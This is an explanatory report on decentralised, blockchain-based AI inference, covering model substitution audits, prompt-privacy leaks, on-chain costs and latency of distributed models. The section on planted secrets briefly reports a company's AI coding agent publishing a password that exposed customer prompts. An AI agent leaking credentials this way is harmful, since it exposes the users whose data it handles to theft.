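# Can decentralised AI on blockchains deliver verifiable, trustworthy model outputs that centralised providers cannot?

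## What do advocates of AI on blockchains say it can guarantee?

Decentralised AI runs models on machines that belong to many independent owners, instead of in one company's data centres. Several projects coordinate those machines with a blockchain, the kind of shared public record that underlies Bitcoin. Most of these projects sell inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output, and some also train models. Their backers promise that outsiders can check the answers and that no company or government can cut users off, two guarantees that ordinary AI providers seldom offer.

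### One request and what it takes on trust

Suppose a small lender pays a hosting company to run a large open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it computes. The lender's software sends a prompt containing a loan application, some bank statements and a question about whether the stated income is plausible. The lender gets text back a few seconds later but can't see what happened in between.

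Instead of the advertised model, a host may run a smaller one, or a compressed copy of the right one, and keep the difference in cost. This is called model substitution. A routing service could also be responsible, since many requests pass through one that picks the host. According to the AI developer Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user today cannot check which model answered, and judging from the text alone is unreliable even when the answers are good. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a proposal for checked inference on blockchains, states the requirement formally. A user sends a query q, receives a response r, and wants assurance that r = F_θ(q), where F_θ is the model with the agreed weights θ. The equation fails if the response comes from a cheaper model F_θ′, if it is an old answer pulled from storage, or if someone altered the query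 on the way. Integrity here means that the stated model ran on the stated prompt.

The lender also wants privacy, because loan applications are confidential and the host can normally read them. Many hosts promise "zero data retention", but customers cannot check whether they keep that promise. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, so any use of them showed that somebody had read it. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the planted links or credentials, often despite zero-retention flags.

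Availability means that the service stays up and stays open to the lender. The host can go down, retire the model, close the lender's account or obey a government order to cut off service. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that when Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood went offline within minutes.

The model may also fail on accuracy, presumably the lender's original concern, by misreading a bank statement. The right model can run on the right prompt, in private, on a service that never fails, and still give the lender a false answer.

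Much of the technical literature blurs the difference between integrity and accuracy, mostly because engineers call a computation "correct" when it followed its instructions. *VeriLLM* (2025), another protocol for decentralised inference, names "verifiable correctness" as the central challenge of the field, but uses the phrase to mean integrity. The term "verifiable inference" also refers to integrity. It covers any method that lets an outsider check that a stated model produced a given output from a given input, but not whether that output is true.

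### The parts of a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger kept as identical copies on many computers, with no master copy. Entries are added in batches called blocks. Each block carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The computers agree on which block comes next by following a rule called the consensus mechanism. Bitcoin's computers compete at a calculation that uses a lot of energy, which makes rewriting the record prohibitively expensive.

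Ethereum and most newer chains rely on deposits instead. Validators lock up money, called their stake, for the right to propose and confirm blocks. If a validator provably cheats, for instance by signing two conflicting blocks, the network confiscates some or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing. A transaction reaches finality when nobody can reverse it. Until then, a payment that looks complete may disappear, because the network may settle on a different version of the latest blocks. Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can take part without an operator's approval.

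A smart contract is a program stored on the chain that can hold money and release it under rules fixed in its code. Every validating computer runs the program and compares results, so users do not have to trust any one of them. This repetition also makes computation on a chain expensive. Users pay a fee, called gas, for each operation, and every block has a gas limit. A contract can only access data already on the chain. If its rules depend on a share price or a model's assessment of a loan application, someone has to supply that information from outside, and the contract cannot verify on its own that it is genuine.

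### What goes on the chain and what stays off it

*AZR* (2026), a University of Colorado paper on checking AI results for blockchains, rules out running the model inside the smart contract, where every validator would check it. Even a modest transformer, the standard design for language models, would exceed Ethereum's limit per block by many orders of magnitude. A model with eight billion weights needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). Ethereum charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so a single token would use roughly 64 billion gas, before any charge for reading the weights. At the end of 2025, the limit was 60 million gas per block. One token would therefore fill about a thousand blocks, which would take about three and a half hours at twelve seconds per block.

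So the model runs on an ordinary computer and the blockchain keeps the records. Details vary, but a fully equipped system handles a request roughly as follows.

1. The machine's operator registers with a smart contract and locks up a stake. The operator also publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the operator to one exact set of weights.
2. The user places a payment in the contract and sends the prompt to the operator over the ordinary internet, often through a coordinator that picks a free machine.
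3. The machine runs the model and returns the answer.
4. The operator records a fingerprint of the answer on the chain, or in cheaper storage linked to it. Some systems require evidence as well. This may be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the computation followed its rules without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. Or it may be an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that is supposed to shield code and data from the machine's owner.
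5. The contract checks the evidence. Under optimistic verification there is none to check at this stage: the result stands unless someone challenges it within a fixed time, the challenge window, and shows it to be wrong.
6. The operator collects the payment, or loses the stake.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes an optimistic system in which operators post encrypted results to a storage service, where the challenge period begins. Many projects do much less, and some use the chain for little besides payments. Delphi Digital (2026), a crypto research firm, breaks a decentralised request into ten steps and tells investors to ask which of them are actually decentralised. In its breakdown, the prompt is readable from the fourth step to the sixth, nothing ties the output to the claimed model until the eighth, and a buyer who gets a bad answer doesn't learn what remedy is available until the ninth.

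### The case for it

The most specific argument concerns smart contracts. A contract that lends money might rely on a model to judge collateral. It cannot double-check the model's answer, and once it has paid out there is, in Wu's phrase, "no undo button". *AZR* gives the example of trading software that sells off a borrower's six-figure position because of the output of a language model running off the chain. If the output was wrong and nobody noticed, the money cannot be recovered. *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence*, from Chainlink, a company that supplies smart contracts with outside data, concludes that contracts cannot safely use AI outputs unless each one comes with a "mathematical receipt" that the blockchain can check.

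*The Cognitive Penalty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to DAOs, organisations whose members run a shared treasury through smart contracts. If a DAO lets a model veto suspicious withdrawals, the veto affects real money, so it has to come with a proof or remain open to challenge. A model that reasons at length before ruling can write about 7,500 tokens. In April 2026 the paper judged proving that much text infeasible for frequent use, and publishing it for challengers to audit would cost too much in gas fees. The paper instead proposes that the model rule at once with hardly any written reasoning, which took under 13 seconds.

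*EigenAI* reasonably argues that verifiable inference is most useful when an output triggers an irreversible action or settles a dispute between parties who distrust each other. This describes AI traders and models that decide who won a bet in a prediction market. Outside blockchains, the lender with its loan applications fits less well, because it has a contract with a named company, can complain or switch providers, and can have staff review doubtful cases before any money moves.

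Advocates' second argument to such customers is that a provider can silently replace or retune a model overnight and keep the old name. According to *EigenAI*, today's cloud services give "no cryptographic or economic assurance" that the claimed model ran on the claimed input. A published commitment would supply the cryptographic assurance, since new weights produce a new fingerprint, provided that something also ties each answer to the committed weights. The stake supplies the economic assurance. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI, makes the strongest claim: "Safety is enforced by economics", so that honest behaviour is profitable and malicious behaviour loses money. That holds only if somebody catches cheats often enough and the penalty exceeds what they gained. Both conditions need empirical evidence, which a protocol's stated rules cannot provide.

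The remaining argument, which has the widest appeal, is about control. *VeriLLM* lists openness, fault tolerance and fairer access among the aims of decentralised inference. Grayscale, which sells crypto investments, speaks of open networks "free from centralized control". *TRUST* sets out a vision of a network that no entity can censor, manipulate or shut down.

Delphi Digital considers resistance to censorship the main benefit of decentralised inference, and lower prices, privacy and verifiable inference secondary. In mid-2026 it described a hypothetical case in which a Chinese company releases the weights of a model called GLM-6 that equals the best American ones, and the US government bars companies from serving or using it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft comply, routing services refuse to list it, and the main download site eventually removes it. By then thousands of copies are in circulation,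 and decentralised networks continue to serve the model because they have no central authority to receive the order and no single machine whose removal would stop the service. Delphi Digital therefore calls decentralised inference "a hedge against censorship of intelligence", whether by a government or by a laboratory that withholds its models.

The analyst, who holds coins in some of the projects under discussion, acknowledges that a model that could do serious damage would spread in the same way, and calls this inevitable without calling it good. The argument also depends on the weights being public, a limit that the scenario makes easy to miss. If a company keeps its weights private, a network of independent machines has no model to serve, however hard the network is to shut down.

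Delphi Digital puts availability first and *EigenAI* puts integrity first, which leads to different systems. Sceptics start from this difference, because checking a computation and spreading control are separate goals. A single company can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, without a network of independent owners, and Anthropic is working on such a scheme. A network of a thousand independent owners still needs checking, because each owner could otherwise run any model. Checking also often moves trust to someone else. Delphi Digital, though sympathetic, warns that a TEE "does not remove trust, it relocates it", from the machine's operator to the chip maker and the developers of the protected software. Nor does either goal make an answer true. Chainlink's definition opens with a guarantee that the model "executed correctly" and moves in the next sentence to outputs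 that are "accurate and trustworthy", but a model can run correctly and still give a wrong answer. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of the leading projects, the finance scholar Mafrur (2025) asks what they add to centralised services, and the subtitle raises the possibility that the decentralisation is an illusion.

### The projects and their size

The label covers businesses that have little in common.

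- Answer markets such as Bittensor pay operators according to scores that validators give their output, a form of consensus that *HadAgent* (2026), a rival design, calls "fundamentally subjective".
- Verification layers bring checked model outputs to smart contracts; Ritual does it with TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs, EigenAI by making runs exactly repeatable so that others can challenge them.
- Rental markets, among them Akash, Render and io.net, let owners hire out their GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.
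- Swarms split one large model across many people's machines, as the research project Petals did in 2022 and newer ventures such as c0mpute and Parallax do now.
- Private-inference hosts such as Phala and NEAR AI run models inside TEEs and give customers attestations to check.
- Proxies and resellers, of which Venice is the best known, offer access to models through crypto-based payment or credits while the computing itself stays centralised.
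- Training networks such as Gensyn apply similar methods of settling disputes to the making of models.

The sector looks large when measured by the market value of its coins. The coins in CoinGecko's *Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) Coins by Market Cap* are worth about $22 billion in total, though that figure can move by 5% in a day and many of the 1,557 coins have nothing to do with inference. The largest, at $5.7 billion, is NEAR, a general-purpose blockchain with an AI business attached. Bittensor follows at $2.9 billion, with Venice at $1.2 billion and Render at about $0.8 billion. Wu, a researcher at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, put AI and computing coins at 1 to 2% of the crypto market in May 2026.

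Revenue is much smaller. By Wu's figures, Bittensor's whole network took in $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, and its leading sub-network, Chutes, pays operators 20 to 40 times more in newly issued coins than it earns from customers. Wu compares this to the early subsidies of the big cloud companies. The comparison is fair up to a point, but coin buyers are paying for most of the service. Claims about capacity need similar care. The rental market io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, including fake sign-ups from 2024, but only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

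Usage is the hardest thing to measure because no one counts it across networks, but the routing service OpenRouter gives some idea. It handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, and hosts that use TEEs carry 0.5% of that or less, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). Phala alone carried 40 to 75 billion of OpenRouter's tokens a day until 11 November 2026 and none afterwards. Miller thinks it was one of the three hosts that OpenRouter disconnected over the Dragos findings. Networks built on home hardware are smaller still. Dolphin, which pools the graphics cards of gamers and other private owners, had by its own count generated 3.2 billion tokens in total when Delphi Digital profiled it in mid-2026, about as many as OpenRouter handled every eleven seconds in November.

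## How often do hosted AI services break their promises, and can users tell?

Nearly all hosted inference runs through ordinary companies, so the demand for verification depends on how often those companies serve the wrong model or mishandle prompts. Nobody knows the overall rate, and the most detailed evidence on model substitution covers the least reputable part of the market.

### Unofficial resellers

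OpenAI does not offer its API, which other software uses to send requests to its models, in China, Russia or Iran, and its prices put off many students and academics. Third parties therefore resell access, against the official terms and without documenting where the requests go. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and checks whether they deliver the models they advertise.

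The team began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences whose authors had published their code. Ninety-two of the projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these shadow APIs, found more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. This produced a list of 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services.

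Zhang and colleagues then audited eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). They identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends questions chosen to tell models apart, converts the replies into a set of numbers and finds the known model with the closest match. The result is a guess based on behaviour, unlike the cryptographic fingerprint in a commitment. In a trial on endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases.

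Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model poorly. Only six of the eleven matched a weaker model. One of these, sold as GPT-4o-mini, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Four others matched a larger or newer model, and one matched a particular release of the right model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, which has nine billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly score so well. Perhaps the sellers switched models between requests, or ran a strong model that LLMmap had no record of. The audit is better at detecting a mismatch than at identifying the model behind it.

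Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37% on each service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, a proof that the advertised weights had run would not have caught the problem, so a useful check has to cover the settings as well as the weights. The team found no link between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though with a sample of 24 they could easily have missed a moderate one.

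Zhang and colleagues ran the audit from September to December 2025 and do not extend its results to the other 14 services. They also left out OpenRouter and other intermediaries that disclose how they route requests. The 45.83% figure therefore covers only three grey-market sellers and cannot be generalised to hosted AI.

### Testing a service against a reference copy

With an open-weight model, a customer can run the same weights privately and compare its answers with the provider's. Comparing single answers is useless because language models pick their words partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same prompt differently. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead compares the distributions of answers from the two sources, and later audits have built on this method.

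1. The tester chooses some prompts and runs the published weights on a trusted machine, collecting around ten answers to each prompt.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collects as many answers again.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program goes through the two texts position by position and records how often they agree.
4. The program averages this agreement within the reference answers (R), within the service's answers (S), and between the two sets (B). It then computes D = R + S − 2B, a squared distance between the two distributions.
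5. The program shuffles all the answers into two arbitrary groups, recomputes D, and repeats this many times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the service is not running the reference model in the reference way.

Suppose the reference answers agree with one another at 30% of positions on average, the service's answers agree with one another at 34%, and answers from different sets agree at 22%. Then D is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20. If the service ran an identical model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

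A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real difference. *Model Equality Testing* reports a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and time). It also reports that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 differed detectably from Meta's published weights. These were mainstream hosts, so the finding matters more to ordinary customers than the shadow-API figure. The differences are not necessarily evidence of fraud, since quantisation, a hidden watermark or a software fault could each produce one.

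Zhang and colleagues also tried this test on their known endpoints, where it missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases. The proportion of flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is. If ten endpoints in a hundred cheat, the test will flag about eight of them and about four of the 90 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged endpoints will be honest.

### How hosts confuse or defeat the test

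Honest hosts often fail tests because they run the right model differently from the tester. They choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each word), add system prompts and use different software, usually without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore does not assume that a service uses the tester's settings. It uses the published weights to calculate how likely the genuine model was to write each returned text, adjusting for temperature.

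*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well another audit distinguishes a swapped model from a changed setting. The audit flagged 78% of cases where the service swapped the model on every request, and 8% where it only changed the temperature slightly. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model moved between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the customer paid for. As the Gemini results suggest, a customer who pays for full reasoning and gets the minimum has a fair complaint.

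A dishonest host can cheat in ways that are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several, including quantising the model, restricting what the API returns, and recognising test questions and answering those honestly. Test questions are easy to recognise when a tester sends ten copies of a well-known benchmark question, because normal traffic looks nothing like that. Testers can disguise their queries by using new prompts and ordinary accounts, and *API-TAIL* makes this easier because it needs only one reply per prompt.

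Substitution is harder to detect when a host does it for only some requests. If the host sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, its overall output distribution is a tenth as far from the genuine model's as the cheaper model's is. D is a squared distance, so it falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs on the order of a hundred times as many samples for the same chance of detection. The host still saves money on a tenth of its traffic. *API-TAIL* calls such low substitution rates the "hard and economically relevant regime".

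Even a perfect test of this kind would only describe a batch of requests. The small lender could learn from it that its host usually runs the right model, but not whether the right model handled a particular loan application. That may be enough for a customer who can switch hosts, but a smart contract about to release money needs evidence about the specific answer it is acting on, which sampling cannot provide.

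### Two million planted secrets

Privacy is harder to audit than substitution, because a host that copies a prompt can still return a perfect answer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos got around this by planting fake secrets in prompts. Some were keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, and others were server passwords and references to private code (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Each secret went to only one provider, so if anyone used it, Dragos could tell both that it had leaked and which provider was involved.

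*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the companies' statements, describes the three breaches. At one provider, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero data retention. Providers are not supposed to keep such prompts after answering them, but that does not stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

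Resale markets leaked prompts without any break-in, because the lowest bidder takes each request and can read and store the prompt by turning on logging. The sellers Dragos traced tried the planted passwords one after another on its decoy servers. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Dragos did not name the market.

One leak happened at Together AI, a large host of open-weight models, which had kept samples of customer prompts from June and July for software testing. The company's AI coding agent then published a password to the private store holding them, as Faisal reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026). An outsider downloaded the samples, including five of Dragos's decoys.

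Within days, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of the labels were withdrawn only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected, and it is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. The company has not named the three providers, but it links to incident notices from Together, Novita and the private-inference host Phala.

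Dragos's count of three is a minimum, because its method misses anyone who copies a prompt but doesn't use the bait. The method can also overstate a leak, because an automatic security scanner that opens a link leaves much the same trace as a spy. Neither point weakens the main finding, since a scanner would not be expected to log in with a stolen key. Proof that the right model ran would not have prevented any of these thefts, because the victims needed protection for the prompt itself.

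### Laboratories that serve their own models

There is much less evidence about laboratories. Outsiders have no reference copy for checking whether a closed model has been substituted, because the only copy available to them is the one the laboratory serves. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to use the official APIs as their reference, while noting that the companies may change those models without announcing it. A customer can notice a change by comparing answers from month to month, but cannot tell whether the laboratory swapped the model, compressed it or adjusted a setting. None of these audits found a laboratory substituting a model, but they were not designed to detect that.

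There is some direct evidence on privacy. Dragos found that a Chinese laboratory's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had collected links from requests that other companies forwarded, and had automatically opened some of them. It has switched this off for the routes it identified and deleted the stored links. It found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it examined. However, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as leaked.

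Dragos also recorded some large US providers fetching the planted links again after answering, though a repeat visit is far weaker evidence than a stolen key. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. Reading prompts for that purpose breaks a promise only if the company has promised not to, as it does when it sells zero retention.

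A customer who buys directly from the company running the model has fewer parties to trust. A routing service may put several layers between the customer and the machine, each with access to the whole prompt and answer. Dragos considers direct purchase the least exposed way to use a hosted model, although a breach or a data-sharing agreement can still reveal the prompt. Customers who want to keep their prompts entirely in their own hands can run an open-weight model themselves. The cheapest complete machine among Dragos's examples costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks only the most sensitive work justifies it for most teams.

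## Where does the model run, and how fast can such a network answer?

A decentralised network can run a model on every computer that maintains the blockchain, on one machine outside the chain, or split across several machines that pass intermediate results over the internet. This choice largely determines how long a user waits and also affects who can read the prompt.

### Inside a smart contract

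A model with eight billion weights would fill about a thousand Ethereum blocks per token, and a much smaller one would fill fewer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights and writes passable English. It represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and passes the list through 12 layers. The multiplications for one new token add up as follows.

1. In each layer, a step called attention, which draws in information from earlier words, multiplies the list by four tables of 768 × 768 weights. That takes 4 × 768², or about 2.4 million multiplications.
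2. The rest of the layer stretches the list to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back, which takes 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million.
3. Twelve layers therefore need about 85 million.
4. To choose the next token, the model scores all 50,257 entries in its vocabulary. That takes 768 × 50,257, or another 38.6 million.

Generating one token takes about 124 million multiplications and roughly as many additions. At 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, this arithmetic uses about 990 million gas. A real program would need several times as much, because Ethereum also charges for fetching and storing each number.

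At the late-2025 limit of 60 million gas per block, the arithmetic alone for one token would fill more than 16 blocks, which would take over three minutes. A 500-token answer would take more than a day, even if nobody else were using Ethereum. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction, which Ethereum has since adopted, so each token would need at least 59 transactions. At a fee of one gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit of gas, a token would cost about one ether.

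Ethereum's capacity is growing, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes a path to 200 million gas per block and beyond. At 200 million, GPT-2 would take about a minute per token. Developers had planned to try that limit on a test network in October 2026 but postponed it (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*). The Glamsterdam upgrade they were testing is now due on the test network on 15 December, but Cryptured's *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (2026) gives no date for the live chain.

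The Internet Computer, a blockchain developed by the DFINITY Foundation, was built for more demanding programs. It divides its machines into groups, typically of 13, and only the machines in one group repeat a given computation, whereas on Ethereum every validator does. A single call can run up to 40 billion instructions, more than enough to generate one GPT-2 token. DFINITY demonstrated image classification and face recognition inside smart contracts in 2024, and developers have since run GPT-2 and a version of the Chinese model Qwen with half a billion weights. For larger models, DFINITY's language-model service passes prompts to machines outside the chain.

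Running the model in a smart contract gives strong integrity, but on Ethereum it gives no privacy, because the prompt would enter a permanent public record.

### One machine, with the chain for settlement

Most projects keep the model on a single machine and use the chain for records and payment. The user waits about as long as with any other host, since the machine can send text back without waiting for a block. Home hardware can add some delay. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which home machines connect through a relay, and a machine must first load the requested model if it isn't already in memory. The market is meant for jobs that fit on one consumer graphics card and can wait a few seconds, such as translating or summarising documents in bulk.

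A smart contract waits longer for an answer than a human reader does. Suppose a model writes a 200-token judgement of some collateral at 50 tokens a second, which takes four seconds. The operator then submits it to Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds, so the answer reaches the chain after another six seconds on average if the next block has room. Finality takes another 13 to 19 minutes, because validators vote in rounds of 32 blocks and must complete two more rounds after the one that contains the answer.

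A contract on the same chain can often act on an answer before it is final. If the network discards the block containing the answer, it also discards whatever the contract did in response, so the two remain consistent. Finality matters once the decision has effects outside the chain, for instance if the small lender sends dollars from its bank account because the contract approved a loan.

Optimistic verification adds the delay of the challenge window. A contract that acts before the window closes takes a real risk, because a successful challenge does not bring back money already sent. A faster chain doesn't help much, since challengers still need time to rerun the model and object. Systems that require a zero-knowledge proof have to wait for it, and according to *AZR*, current methods are far too slow for interactive use with large language models.

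Some networks delay the operator's pay rather than the customer's answer. BeeNet, a live service that Lin and Zhang describe, returns answers immediately but withholds the operator's earnings for seven days in case an audit finds cheating. This suits a customer who wants text quickly and can tolerate an occasional bad answer, but not a contract making an irreversible payment, because the money may already have been sent when the audit takes place.

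### A model in pieces

Some models are too large for any one volunteer's machine. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, takes up 352 GB at the usual precision. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculates that it would need 44 machines with 8 GB graphics cards, or 22 with the weights stored at half that precision. The Petals system gives each machine a few consecutive layers. Each token depends on the one before, so the list of numbers for the latest token must pass through all the machines in order before the next token can start.

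Suppose eight machines each run one part of a model in sequence, and every message between them takes 50 milliseconds. Each token needs seven messages to get from the first machine to the last and an eighth to return the result to the first, which takes 8 × 50 = 400 milliseconds. One user therefore gets 2.5 tokens a second and waits 200 seconds for a 500-token answer, even if the computing takes no time.

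More bandwidth would barely help this user, because the messages are small. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, measured 16 KB of data per token for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that halving this did not make their system faster. Distance is a harder limit. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, so a message from London to New York needs at least 28 milliseconds each way.

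Their experiments fit the simple arithmetic well. They split the model across three laptops and added artificial delays to the network between them. A token took 80 milliseconds on the local network and 498 with a one-way delay of 100 milliseconds. Each token required two round trips, so the delay should have added 400 milliseconds, and it added 418.

### What batching and guessing ahead can repair

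In the eight-machine example, each machine is idle most of the time. Batching uses that time by processing many users' requests together. With 32 users, the network could produce 32 × 2.5 = 80 tokens a second, but each user would still wait 200 seconds. The same trade-off exists inside a data centre. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on eight data-centre GPUs and got 4.18 tokens a second for one request and a total of 100.6 for 32 requests. Total output rose 24-fold, while each request ran about a quarter slower.

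Over the internet, batching also adds delay because the messages grow with the number of users. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured 416 KB per message for a batch of 32. A slow home connection of 20 megabits a second needs about 170 milliseconds to send that much, before any delay from distance. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the messages and divides each batch so that some requests travel while others are being computed. Using three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens a second in total from a 30-billion-weight model, compared with 89 for Petals. That is only 3.4 tokens a second per request, and Chen and colleagues recommend such networks for offline work where nobody is waiting.

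Speculative decoding does help the individual user. A small model on the user's side guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one trip through the chain of machines, keeping the guesses up to the first mistake. If each trip yields three tokens on average, the eight-machine network produces 7.5 tokens a second and finishes a 500-token answer in 67 seconds. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam found a similar gain in a simpler simulation of a 100-millisecond delay, where guessing three tokens at a time raised the speed from 2.77 to 7.31 tokens a second.

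Guessing ahead and batching combine poorly because every guess makes the message larger, and a batch multiplies that increase by the number of users. When Chen and colleagues combined the two on links of 250 megabits a second, total output fell from 95 tokens a second to 75, even after they discarded the least promising guesses.

Speculative decoding can also affect integrity. Its usual form does not change the large model's output. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Gradient, reports a further 15 to 20% gain in speed when the large model checks each guessed word more or less strictly depending on the word's importance. Looser checking presumably lets through some words that the large model would not have chosen. A customer who paid for the large model would then receive text partly chosen by a smaller one, and a commitment to the large model's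 weights alone would not reveal this.

### Measured speeds

The Petals project has the longest record of measurements. In its real-world trial, 14 servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens a second. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), a later paper, adds controlled tests with Meta's Llama 2. The table compares these with the laptop and BloomBee results, none of which use speculative decoding. The waiting times are calculated from the speeds and exclude the time needed to read the prompt.

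| Model and machines | Network delay | Tokens per second for one request | Wait for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one laptop | none | 24.5 | 20 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three laptops | local network | 12.5 | 40 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three laptops | 50 ms one way | 3.3 | 2.5 minutes |
| Llama 2 70B, three servers | under 5 ms round trip | 2.3 | 3.6 minutes |
| Llama 2 70B, three servers | 100 ms round trip | 1.6 | 5.3 minutes |
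| LLaMA-30B, three sites, batch of 32 | real internet | 3.4 | 2.5 minutes |
| BLOOM 176B, 14 servers | real internet | 0.8 | 10 minutes |

The hardware differs too much to rank the systems, and the older Petals figures are a poor guide to what current graphics cards could do. But the rows with the same machines show how much delay alone slows generation. Two or three tokens a second would feel slow to anyone reading along, and an AI agent that calls a model dozens of times for one task would take even longer.

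Results for Parallax, Gradient's newer system, are harder to interpret. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (*Parallax*, 2025) ran Qwen3-32B on seven gaming GPUs about 10 milliseconds apart and completed 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, a rival system. They do not report tokens per second. The average latency of 37.6 milliseconds in one test cannot be the time for a whole answer, since a few messages between machines would take that long. Although the paper refers to "real volunteer nodes", the test machines were in data centres, where connections are usually better than in homes. The result supports Parallax's method of assigning layers to machines, but not a claim about speed for home users.

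Lin and Zhang avoid splitting the model by giving each job to one GPU. They report no measured speeds, and the 100 to 1,600 tokens a second in their cost estimates are assumptions. Larger home machines may make splitting less necessary. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes Darkbloom, a network of privately owned Macs that offers selected models with up to 239 billion weights. A single machine signs each response. Splitting remains useful mainly for models too large for any one participant to hold, for which a slow answer may be the only one available.

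### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines can correctly run the same weights on the same prompt and still produce different text because of rounding, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they also repeatedly add up thousands of products at a time.

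The order depends on the hardware because a GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results, and different chips divide the work differently. It also depends on the number of requests in a batch, since the software often divides the work differently for a large batch than for a small one. A customer's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the machine.

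The rounding differences are usually too small to affect the text, but occasionally two candidate words have nearly equal scores and a rounding difference changes which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer can be completely different. If this happened to one token in a thousand, two honest machines would produce different 500-token answers about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), even though both answers could be equally accurate.

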